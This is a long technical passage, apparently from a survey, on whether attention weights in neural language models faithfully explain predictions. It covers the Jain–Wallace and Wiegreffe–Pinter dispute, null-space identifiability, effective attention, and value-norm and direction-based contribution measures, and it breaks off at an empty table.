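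Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but challenged the swapped weights. Their first objection is that a trained component computes attention weights from the hidden states, and training adjusted that component together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace disconnected it and chose their own weights separately for each text. They showed that other weights can give the same prediction, but not that any trained network would produce those weights. Bibal and colleagues quote Ju and colleagues (2021), who say more bluntly that a network with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model". Jain and Wallace had conceded part of this, noting that the attention component might be very unlikely to generate their alternative weights.

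The second objection is that the existence of other weights that give the same prediction does not imply that the network used weights other than the ones it computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". A binary classifier reduces its input to one number, and an average IMDB review gives it 179 hidden states to combine, so many different sets of weights are bound to produce the same result. For long enough texts, this follows from algebra.

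Pawar and colleagues still rely on this argument to defend the attention weights in their statute-prediction system. They also check how the predictions change when they remove the most heavily weighted sentences.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests, using the same recurrent design and six of the same datasets. They scored the networks by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the network detects.

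### Does the task need attention?

For the first test, they trained a version of the network with equal attention weights on every word. If it did as well as the ordinary network, they argued, the learned weights contributed nothing worth explaining. The F1 scores were close on AG News (0.964 for the ordinary network and 0.960 with equal weights), 20 Newsgroups (0.942 and 0.934) and SST (0.831 and 0.822). The learned weights made more difference on IMDB (0.902 and 0.879), on telling acute from chronic anemia (0.938 and 0.899) and on diabetes (0.775 and 0.706).

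Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case. This excludes some of Jain and Wallace's most striking examples against attention, but by the same reasoning, anyone who draws a heat map for a task like the dropped ones should expect it to explain little.

Training a network with equal weights has another limitation as a test. It shows what the task requires, but a heat map is supposed to explain a particular trained network. In Vashishth and colleagues' results on IMDB film reviews, a network that had equal weights throughout training lost only 0.8 points, while one that had learned its own weights lost 6.3 when they were replaced with equal ones. This suggests that a network trained with attention can depend on it to some extent even when the task barely needs it. The results also support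 the first objection, since they show how closely the rest of a network adapts to the weights it was trained with.

### How much do weights vary between training runs?

Jain and Wallace gave no baseline for how much two sets of weights would normally differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied one by retraining the network from different random seeds, which set its initial parameters, and comparing eight such runs. The weights changed surprisingly little on SST, but on the diabetes dataset they varied widely between runs for patients without the disease. Changing the seed was enough to cause this variation, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace's search found for those patients are less remarkable.

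That correction is fair, but it does not clearly support using attention as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say in the slides for their talk that attention might be bad for explanation if trained models can give similar predictions with different attention weights, and here retraining alone produced that result. Each heat map may still accurately describe its own network, because two networks can reach the same answer in different ways. But a doctor who wants to learn which phrases in a discharge summary rule out diabetes should not trust a map that changes with the random seed.

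Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied this question in transformers. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, they trained small GPT-style language models from scratch up to 50 times each. They then matched each attention head in one run with the head in the same layer of every other run whose attention weights were most similar over a set of 100 prompts. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer, where 1 means identical, and about 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 is a generous figure, because it counts only the best match out of eight. Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew longer. A heat map from one middle-layer head may therefore have no close counterpart in another model with the same design and training data.

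### Training a network to have different weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main answer to Jain and Wallace was an adversary that met their own first objection. Instead of choosing weights text by text, they trained a second network whose attention component had to produce different weights from the first network's on every text, using one set of parameters. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

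where *a* is the adversary, *b* is the original network, and KL is a measure of how far one weighting departs from another. The constant λ sets how much a difference in weights is worth compared with a difference in predictions. At λ = 0 the adversary only copies the original's predictions.

On IMDB, copying alone produced weights with an average divergence of 0.043 from the original's, and the predictions differed by 0.011. With λ at 0.0008, the divergence rose to 0.405, but the predictions differed by only 0.014, and F1 was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original network. Similarly, on the other datasets, the adversary reached a divergence of 0.409 on diabetes (F1 0.775), 0.481 on anemia (F1 0.942) and 0.514 on SST (F1 0.823), with each F1 within 0.01 of the original network's.

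Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results confirm that alternative weights exist for some classification tasks. They also grant that on most datasets the weights could change a lot before the predictions got much worse, which supports the view that attention is easy to manipulate. But they dispute the degree. In a snippet of a review praising Tom and Peter Finch, Jain and Wallace's method had put all the weight on one arbitrary word, but the trained adversary could not move as far from the original weights, and several words still had weights above 0.1. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter write that different weights exist but are not necessarily as prevalent as others had claimed.

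The full results are less favorable to attention than this summary. With a slightly larger λ, the IMDB adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, almost 90% of the maximum, and still had an F1 of 0.905. On SST, the weights could also diverge by almost any amount with little loss in F1. On Diabetes, however, a divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690, below that of the network with equal weights. Diabetes was also the dataset where attention had improved F1 the most.

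Other studies have found limits to the adversary. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried it on question answering and on inference between sentences, but could not get it to produce different weights. This fits the heavy losses from shuffling on the same kinds of task, though it does not prove that no such weights exist. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, reran the adversary on four datasets. Its predictions stayed close to the original model's on IMDB (a typical difference of 0.03) but not on 20 Newsgroups (0.20). They attribute the larger difference to the small size of the 20 Newsgroups dataset.

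### Weights as guides for a simpler network

The remaining test asked whether attention weights are of any use outside the network that computed them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple classifier that processes each word separately, with no access to its neighbours, and then averages the results. They fixed the weights of that average in advance, for training and testing alike. The table gives the F1 scores for four sources of weights:

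| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights beat equal weights on every dataset, and they beat the weights the simple classifier learned for itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the LSTM's weights capture something about word importance that does not depend on one particular network. The adversary's weights did badly on three datasets, and on SST and IMDB they were much worse than equal weights. These weights came from the more extreme adversary, with a divergence of 0.615 on IMDB, not the one at 0.405. The LSTM's and the adversary's weights are therefore not equally informative about the words, even though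 they support almost the same predictions inside their own networks.

This is good evidence that learned attention weights are not arbitrary, but it does not show that they are faithful, because the test measures how useful the weights are to a different network rather than what the network that produced them relied on. The simple classifier receives only the word at each position. The adversary may put its weight on "was" because its hidden state there contains information from "waste". Its heat map would then be a poor guide to the words, even though the weights correctly describe what that network averaged. The LSTM's weights come from a network that processed the whole text, so they can give the simple classifier some information about context that it otherwise lacks.

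Anemia is an exception, because the adversary's weights worked as well there as the original's, scoring 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that the dataset is skewed towards positive cases, and that those cases contain a handful of telltale words which an adversary can hardly avoid. They add that the adversary's weights were closer to the original's than on the other datasets, with a divergence of about 0.58. But that is still large, more than twice the divergence from swapping the weights of "cat" and "the" in the three-word example. Equal weights already scored 0.873 on this task, so one set of weights had little room to beat another. Even so, two very different sets of weights were equally good guides, as Jain and Wallace would have predicted.

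### What swapped weights can prove

Jain and Wallace's argument assumes that if certain weights explain a prediction, other weights would have led to a different one. That is often a sensible test of a cause, but it can fail when there is redundancy. Leave-one-out fails for the same reason when a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", because removing either word leaves the other to support the same prediction.

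Naim and Asher give the example of a review with several favourable passages, where different weightings can each be sufficient for the prediction. They think this redundancy may be harmless in classification, though it leaves people wanting to know what the sufficient weightings have in common. Jain and Wallace think a model should highlight all the plausible explanations in such a case, but they allow that someone else might be satisfied with one that is sufficient. However, attention weights must sum to 1, so if a model highlighted ten equally good words, each would get 0.1 and the map would look as if nothing much mattered.

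Redundant evidence does not explain the film review, however, since "was" is not evidence that a film is bad. More likely, the LSTM had already mixed the words together in its hidden states, including the one at "waste". The network did draw most heavily on the position labelled "waste", even if other weightings give the same prediction. The swap seems mainly to cast doubt on whether the network was therefore relying on the word itself. Consistent with this, Jain and Wallace found that here too attention did better with simple encoders that do not mix words.

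Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection is a good reply to the claim that "was" is an equally good explanation, because the network did not compute the substituted weights and perhaps never would. But it is a poor reply to the claim that the prediction did not depend on where the weight went, because replacing a part by hand is an ordinary way to find out what the part does, even if the machine could not have made the replacement itself.

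Their trained adversary avoids the objection, but it is a different network. Its agreement with the original counts against the original's heat map only if two networks with the same predictions must have reached them in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this as an often unstated assumption in tests of faithfulness. Bibal and colleagues report that Jacovi and Goldberg place Wiegreffe and Pinter's work nearer to this assumption than Jain and Wallace's, which compares explanations of a single prediction. The assumption is hard to believe in general, since two doctors may agree on every diagnosis although one uses blood tests and the other symptoms.

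Jain and Wallace kept the network but gave it weights it would not have computed, while Wiegreffe and Pinter changed the network so that it computed different weights itself. Neither experiment directly tests whether the original weights identify what the original network relied on. Changing only the weights while holding the hidden states fixed does isolate one effect of the weights, though it doesn't show how information about words got into the hidden states. Grimsley and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Bibal and colleagues, therefore go too far in thinking that no causal test could show whether the weights identify what the network relied on. Their reason is that the link between attention and output cannot be isolated from the rest of the model.

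### Unique, faithful or plausible

If an explanation has to be unique, attention weights fail on most of the classification datasets in this dispute, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's own adversarially trained models help to show. They agree that the requirement makes sense for someone who wants to understand how a model as a whole gets from inputs to outputs. But it is a demanding requirement, and other methods fail it too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithm a network has learned and to confirm it by intervening on the network's internal states. The paper found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even under strict causal criteria, so anyone who rejects attention only because it is not unique would have to reject many other explanations as well.

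If an explanation only has to be plausible, it doesn't matter whether alternative weights exist, and the evidence has to come from asking people whether they find the explanation plausible. A faithful explanation can still be implausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of an imagined weather model that really does predict rain because the god of thunder is angry. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) notes that several studies found raw attention weights lacking in plausibility, and proposes training methods to make the weights look more like human reasoning.

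The responsibility claim requires the weights to be faithful, and the existence of alternative weights is little evidence for or against that. An explanation can be faithful without being unique, as in the example of the review with several favourable passages, and a heat map could be wrong even if nobody has managed to manipulate it. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), whose work Bibal and colleagues review, also found that models can rely on tokens that receive almost no attention weight, so a low weight doesn't guarantee that a token is irrelevant.

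Wiegreffe and Pinter advised checking each model and task separately, and a recent example from speech supports this. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) studied a detector of fake speech and compared its attention weights with the effects of intervening on what it attended to. The two were clearly correlated in one test condition (0.62), but in another the same attention mechanism gave a correlation of −0.28, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The attention maps were numerically stable in both conditions, so a user could not have told from the maps alone which ones to trust.

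It is unclear how far the 2019 results apply to current language models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the evidential value of attention weights as contested, and notes that both sides of the debate worked mostly with encoder models that classify texts. In a language model with many heads, changing the weights of one head leaves the other heads in place.

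## When does the mathematics allow many weightings for one output?

Jain and Wallace found alternative weights by searching for them, and Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to produce them. For a single attention head in a transformer, comparing the number of tokens the head reads with the number of entries in each value vector can establish that alternatives exist. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They call a head's attention weights identifiable for a given input if the head's output determines them uniquely, so that someone who knew the value vectors and the output could work out the weights.

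Suppose a head's value vectors have only one entry each, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.0. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 2.0. The middle token would have the darkest shade in a heat map of the first weighting and the lightest in a heat map of the second. Moving 0.4 of the weight from the middle token to the other two, half to each, doesn't change the output because 2 is halfway between 1 and 3.

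With only two tokens, whose values are 1 and 2, each possible output comes from exactly one weighting. The weights must sum to 1, so an output of 1.4 requires weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

### Counting tokens and dimensions

In the general case, one position's weights form a row *a* with *n* entries, one per token. The head adds *aT* to that position's hidden state, where each row of the matrix *T* is a token's value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. If the weights change by *z*, the result is

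$$(a+z)T = aT + zT$$

so the output stays the same whenever *zT* = 0. The changes that meet this condition make up the null space of *T*.

The dimension of the null space is *n*, the number of rows in *T*, minus the rank of *T*, which is the number of those rows that are independent. The rank cannot exceed d_v, the number of entries in a value vector, because each row is a value vector multiplied by another matrix, and that multiplication cannot create new independent directions. The null space therefore has at least *n* − d_v dimensions when *n* is larger than d_v. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 64 independent ways to change a position's weights without changing the head's output.

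Some of these changes would produce weights that do not sum to 1. To exclude them, the entries of *z* must sum to zero. This extra equation leaves at least *n* − d_v − 1 dimensions. In the three-token example, that is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 dimension, along the direction (1, −2, 1).

The weights must also stay positive. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, so every weight can fall a little, and a small enough step in any remaining direction gives a valid weighting. The step can grow until some weight reaches 0. From (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the weights can move toward (0.5, 0, 0.5) or toward (0, 1, 0). Every weighting between those two endpoints gives 2.0, so the middle token can have any weight between 0 and 1 without changing the output.

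Even when infinitely many weightings give the same output, they may all be similar. Brunner and colleagues point out that when nearly all the weight is on one token, the weights may be able to change only slightly or not at all. Suppose the middle of three tokens has a value vector that is the average of the other two. If the weights are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the alternatives run only from (0.97, 0.03, 0) to (0.985, 0, 0.015), and their heat maps all look the same. But if the middle token has the 0.98, the weights can change to (0.5, 0, 0.5), because the other two tokens can replace it. A head that puts nearly all its weight on a token with a distinctive value vector therefore has an almost fixed heat map, however long the text.

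### Long contexts and sparse attention

Current language models read far more tokens than their value vectors have entries. The model card for Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, gives a maximum input of 1,048,576 tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 128 entries per value vector in the 24 of its 93 layers that use a form of the attention described here. At full length, each position's weights in such a head could change in at least 1,048,447 independent directions without affecting its output. Wider heads make little difference at this scale. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with up to 512 entries per value vector, still far fewer than the 262,144 tokens in their training sequences. In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) prove the same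 theorem for long contexts and conclude that distinguishing every weighting of a million tokens would take vectors with about a million entries.

Some recent models compute fewer weights. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, uses sparse attention in those 24 layers. In sparse attention, a small component first selects part of the context, and the head computes weights only over that selection. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 of the 41 layers that cover the whole context select 512 entries each, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). The other 20 compress the context 128 to 1, which still leaves about 8,000 entries for a million tokens. The selecting layers also compress the context before they select from it, according to the developers' report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each weight then applies to a blend of neighbouring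 tokens, so a heat map could not assign it to a single word even if the weighting were unique.

Joshi and colleagues also tested ordinary models with most of their attention weights removed. While Qwen3.5-27B was generating answers to hard retrieval questions, they let it use only the most heavily weighted tokens, plus 64 positions that they always kept. It did nearly as well with four of the top-weighted tokens as with the full context of about 32,000. That leaves 68 weights, which would normally be identifiable in a head with 128-entry value vectors. Much of the freedom to vary the weights in long contexts may therefore involve tiny weights that the model can do without, at least on tasks like this one.

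### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. They split each row of weights into a component inside the null space of *T* and a component at right angles to it, and called the second component effective attention. Multiplying effective attention by *T* gives the same output as the original weights.

*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) describes how to do the computation. The method factorises the value matrix using singular value decomposition, which gives a set of perpendicular directions that span the null space. It then measures how far a row of weights extends along each of these directions and subtracts that component from the row. The method is slow because BERT needs a separate factorisation for each of its 144 heads.

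Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Below 64 tokens, effective attention was identical to the raw weights, as the theorem predicts. Above that length, the correlation between the two fell as the passages grew longer. The largest change was at the separator token, which marks the end of a segment of text. Using the same kind of data, *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) had found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 was on separators. On average, a token that occurs twice in 128 would get about 1/64. That peak disappeared in effective attention, as did a peak on punctuation in the last layers.

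In one layer-4 head, removing the null component made another link easier to see. The largest effective weight away from the diagonal connected "make" to a "them" 48 positions away, which referred to the same people as the object of "make". Brunner and colleagues warn against concluding much from one example.

Sun and Marasović ran a larger comparison, training BERT on five language tasks and sorting 1,000 attention maps per task by their visual pattern. On a task about whether one text follows from another, 43% of the raw maps had a vertical stripe, which usually means many positions put weight on a separator or similar token. Only 14% of the effective maps had one. In the last layer, separators lost their dominance on every task except classifying single sentences from film reviews. The special token at the start of the input, which BERT uses for classification, kept its weight, unlike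 in Brunner and colleagues' example.

One of Sun and Marasović's results is hard to reconcile with the theorem. On a paraphrase task, the share of maps with vertical stripes fell from 47% with raw attention to 17% with effective attention. But Brunner and colleagues give an average length of 58 tokens for examples from the same dataset, so most of the texts should be too short for the two kinds of attention to differ. A possible explanation is that Sun and Marasović padded short inputs with blank positions up to their maximum of 128. The blanks would have their own value vectors and so enlarge the null space. If so, part of the change they report comes from the padding.

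### Does effective attention show what the head used?

Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention because it is the part of the weights that contributes to the output. That is true of the whole row of numbers, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim about individual tokens.

Naim and Asher raise a different objection, that effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are not shares of a whole. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only changes that leave both the output and the sum of the weights unchanged. The table applies both methods to the tokens with values 1, 2 and 3.

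| Raw weights | Output | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.143, 0.286, 0.429 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.143, 0.286, 0.429 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.082, 0.164, 0.246 | 0.758, 0.333, −0.092 |

In the last row, the head put 90% of its weight on the first token, yet that token has the lowest effective weight. When each value vector has only one entry, effective attention is always proportional to the values, and the raw weights only set its scale. Real heads have many more dimensions, so the distortion should be less extreme, but the cause is the same. Effective attention is the smallest set of numbers (by sum of squares) that reproduces the output from the value vectors. Anyone who knows the output and the value vectors can compute it without the weights. It is unique because it discards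 whatever distinguishes the weights the head computed from other weights that would give the same output.

Efficient attention has the same limitation. Its weights sum to 1, but the last row also shows that they can be negative, which Naim and Asher claim to have proved impossible. Efficient attention is therefore not always a probability distribution, so it loses its main advantage over effective attention.

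They tested it on recurrent networks like those in the 2019 dispute. Replacing the weights with their efficient versions hardly changed the predictions, as the algebra requires. They also replaced each weight with 1 minus itself and computed the efficient version of the result, and this changed the predictions. They take this as evidence that different efficient weights give different predictions. But the mathematics guarantees only that the attention layer's output will differ, and a classifier that reduces this output to one probability can still give the same probability for different outputs.

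### Which alternatives can a head produce?

Brunner and colleagues' proof allows any positive weights that sum to 1. However, a head computes its weights from queries and keys, which cannot produce every weighting. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised a similar objection to Jain and Wallace's substituted weights.

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) showed in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that, for any positive weights, some choice of query and key matrices will produce them if queries and keys have at least as many entries as there are tokens and the hidden states are linearly independent. With fewer entries, some weightings can be impossible to produce. In their example, two tokens have the one-entry hidden states 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever the matrices are, so both of its scores are 0 and it gives each token a weight of 0.5.

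Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) used this limit to answer Brunner and colleagues in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. Queries and keys in their model had 64 entries, so the full table of scores, with one row per position, had a rank of at most 64. For each of a set of film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they built 1,000 random alternative sets of weights that were positive, summed to 1 and gave the same output. Every alternative needed a score table of rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

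This shows that most of the alternatives are unavailable to the head, but its weights may still not be unique, as Bhardwaj and colleagues accept. Weightings that meet the rank limit are so rare that random sampling would almost certainly miss them. The researchers' test also changes every position's weights at once, whereas people often read one row of a heat map.

For a single row, whether different weightings can give the same output depends on the keys. If the tokens with values 1, 2 and 3 have the one-entry keys 0, 1 and 0, a query of 1.099 gives weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and a query of −0.693 gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Both weightings give an output of 2.0. If the keys are instead 0, 1 and 2, a larger query always moves weight towards the larger values, so each output comes from exactly one query, and only equal weights give 2.0.

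The second case is probably closer to what usually happens. If the keys and values stay fixed and both have 64 entries, the query has 64 unknowns and the output has 64 numbers to match. Unless the keys and values line up in some special way, a small change to the query that alters the weights will also alter the output. A query far from the original might still give the same output, and changing the keys as well would allow more alternatives.

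The rank limit also rules out fewer attention patterns than it first appears to. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, 2021) proves that a head can approximate any pattern in which each token gives weight to and receives weight from only a few others, using vectors whose dimension grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Low-dimensional queries and keys can therefore produce many different sharply focused heat maps. However, the proof relies on choosing the hidden states to suit the pattern, and in a real model that would also change the value vectors.

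Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest making a model's weights more identifiable by using narrower keys or wider value vectors. With 512-entry value vectors, they found no null space until reviews reached about 380 tokens. In theory the limit could have been 512 tokens, but the value vectors of related words are not fully independent. Accuracy did not fall on ten text classification tasks. On IMDB it was 0.888 with wide values and one-entry keys, and 0.803 with the ordinary design, which has 64-entry keys.

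These were small classifiers, and the same changes may hurt the performance of long-context language models. Tokui and colleagues compared models with 128-entry keys and 512-entry values to models with 512-entry keys and 128-entry values. On a test that consists mostly of finding information in long texts, the models with narrow keys scored 31.3 out of 100 and those with wide keys 37.8, averaged over three training runs that varied by several points. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) found that transformers failed to infer a numerical relationship from examples in their input unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of the inputs.

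### What does non-identifiability prove?

Brunner and colleagues say that explanations based on attention "may be unwarranted" if the weights are not identifiable. But researchers can record the weights as the model runs, so they do not have to infer them from the output. Non-identifiability therefore does not affect the mixing claim. If the head computed weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it mixed the value vectors in those proportions.

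The result does limit the responsibility claim. Later layers receive the head's output and not its weights, so nothing they compute on that input can depend on which of two equivalent weightings produced it. Most changes to the weights do alter the output, however. In the example, moving weight from the token with value 2 to the one with value 3 raises it. Naim and Asher's conclusion that non-identifiability rules out explanations of the form "had the weights been different, the prediction would have been different" is therefore too strong, because such explanations fail only for changes within the null space.

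Equivalent weightings can also stop being equivalent when the input changes. If the middle token's value rises from 2 to 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give 2.6 and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 2.2. If the middle value stays at 2 but the first token is removed and the other weights are rescaled, as Serrano and Smith did in their erasure tests, the first weighting gives 2.25 and the second 2.67. So the part of the weights that effective attention removes does not affect the present output, but it does affect how the output would respond to a different or missing token, which is what the responsibility claim is about.

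## How much does a token contribute beyond its weight?

An attention weight of 0.8 means that a head took in 80% of a token's value vector. It does not mean that 80% of the head's output came from that token, because value vectors differ in length and direction. The head multiplies each value vector by its output matrix, which gives a transformed value vector *f*(x_j) for token *j*, and adds up the results:

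$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

Token *j* therefore contributes the vector α_ij *f*(x_j). If a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two tokens whose transformed value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2, their contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.4. The second token has a quarter of the first one's weight but contributes five times as much.

Contributions can also cancel. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 and transformed value vectors of (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). They contribute (0.9, 0), (−0.9, 0) and (0, 0.1), which add up to (0, 0.1). The output equals the third token's contribution, although that token has the lowest weight and the shortest contribution.

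A small contribution does not always mean that a token makes little difference. Language models store the keys and values of earlier tokens, and engineers save memory by deleting some of them, so they need to know what each deletion does. *DropKV* (2026) gives a formula for this. When a head loses token *j* and its other weights grow to sum to 1 again, its output shifts by

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{ij}}\,\big(\text{output}_i - f(x_j)\big)$$

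If the two vectors in the first example point the same way, the output has a length of 0.48. Deleting the second token shifts it by 0.38, but deleting the first shifts it by 1.52, because all the weight then goes to the longer vector. The first token added almost nothing to the output directly, but it took weight away from the second. By the same formula, deleting a token whose vector equals the head's output has no effect, whatever the token's weight.

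A low weight is more informative than a high one. *ForesightKV* (2026) proves that if no value vector is longer than *C*, deleting tokens with a combined weight of ε shifts the output by at most 2*C*ε. A position with a tiny weight therefore has little effect through that head, unless some value vectors are extremely long. This limit applies only to the position, since information about the word there may also reach the head through other positions.

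### Measuring length as well as weight

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed ranking tokens by the length of α*f*(x) instead of by the attention weight α alone. Unlike effective attention, this measure gives different results from the raw weights for short texts as well as long ones. They applied it to all 144 heads of BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens.

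Within a typical head, the standard deviation of the lengths of *f*(x) was 22% of their average. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. The rank correlation between weight and length depended on the type of token:

| Type of token | Correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Start-of-input token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
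| All others | −0.06 |

Separators with high weights usually had short vectors, so they contributed little even though those weights made them prominent in BERT's heat maps. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that a head can use such a token to do almost nothing, because mixing in very short vectors leaves the hidden state nearly unchanged.

For ordinary words, vector length had almost no relation to attention weight, so ignoring length makes a heat map less accurate without consistently biasing it in one direction. The typical spread in length is 22%, so a word with three times another's weight will usually make the larger contribution too. The weights are least reliable for separators and punctuation, and for ordinary words whose weights are close.

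More common words tended to have shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mainly by giving them short vectors, which a heat map of the weights cannot show.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They studied ten models with up to 32 billion parameters and report their main results for Llama 3.2-1B. To score how informative a word is, they inserted each of 800 words into 150 questions and measured how far the model's answers moved from the average over all the words. The hidden states of more informative words lined up better with the directions that each head's value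 and output matrices amplify most, so these words tended to contribute longer vectors to other positions. They also lined up better with the directions that matter most for keys, which may help these words receive more attention weight.

### A test on translation

Kobayashi and colleagues also returned to translation, where researchers can compare attention with human judgements of which words correspond. They trained a German-to-English transformer five times. For each English word, they picked the German word with either the largest weight or the longest contribution. The error rate is 0 when the chosen pairs match the human ones perfectly.

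In the best layer, the average error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. Part of the improvement came from the token that marks the end of a sentence, which often had a large weight but a short vector. Two standard programs for matching words, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

These figures are for the step at which the model reads an English word it has already written. At the step that produces the word, the best layers did much worse, at 47.7% for weights and 41.4% for lengths. Early layers tended to attend to the German counterpart of the word just written, and later layers to the counterpart of the next one. Choosing the right step therefore improved the match more than adding length did. A match with human judgements shows only that the result is plausible. The network could translate a word correctly by relying on some of its neighbours, and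 a faithful measure should then disagree with the human pairs.

### Taking direction into account

Length alone gives the wrong answer when contributions cancel. In the three-token example, it ranks the first two tokens far above the third. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, instead measure how far each contribution extends in the direction of the combined output:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert \text{output}_i\rVert}\,\cos\big(\text{output}_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

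The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The scores sum to 1, and a negative score means that the token's contribution points away from the output. In the example, the three tokens score 0, 0 and 1.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone computed these scores for Llama-3.1-8B, using the combined output of all the heads in a layer. Excluding the first token, attention weights alone accounted for 45% of the variation in the scores. Multiplying the weights by length raised this to 58%, and multiplying them by the cosine raised it to 83%. This shows that direction varies a lot in a modern language model, but it doesn't show that the scores measure importance correctly, because they include the cosine by definition.

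Their other experiment is a better test. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest or lowest ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. They did this in four models with seven or eight billion parameters, on maths problems and educational web pages. Ranking by the absolute size of the new score worked best throughout: removing its top tokens did the most damage, and removing its bottom tokens did the least. Raw weights did worst, and adding direction helped more than adding length. (The main comparison never removed attention sinks, positions such as the first token that receive a lot of weight regardless of their meaning.)

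Zeroing a value vector removes exactly what the new score measures, so the test favors that score over raw weights. Comparing length with direction is fairer because both measures use the value vectors. Direction can also matter in practice. *MomentKV* (2026) points out that the tokens a model keeps in memory and those it deletes can have average value vectors that point in substantially different directions. Deleting tokens can therefore change the direction of the output even when the remaining tokens have most of the weight.

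### The rest of the layer

A head's output is only one of the vectors that go into a position's new hidden state. The residual connection adds the old hidden state. In BERT, layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the sum's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each entry by a learned factor.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed that it is possible to divide the result exactly among the tokens. If *y* is the sum of vectors y_j, then

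$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where *m* is the average entry, *s*(*y*) is the standard deviation for the whole sum, γ and β hold learned numbers, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The division is exact only for the input at hand. Removing one token would change *s*(*y*), and so rescale all the other contributions.

They then compared the total contribution of the other positions with the contribution of the position itself. The figures are the other positions' share of the two lengths combined, averaged over positions and layers, for BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa:

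| What the measure includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
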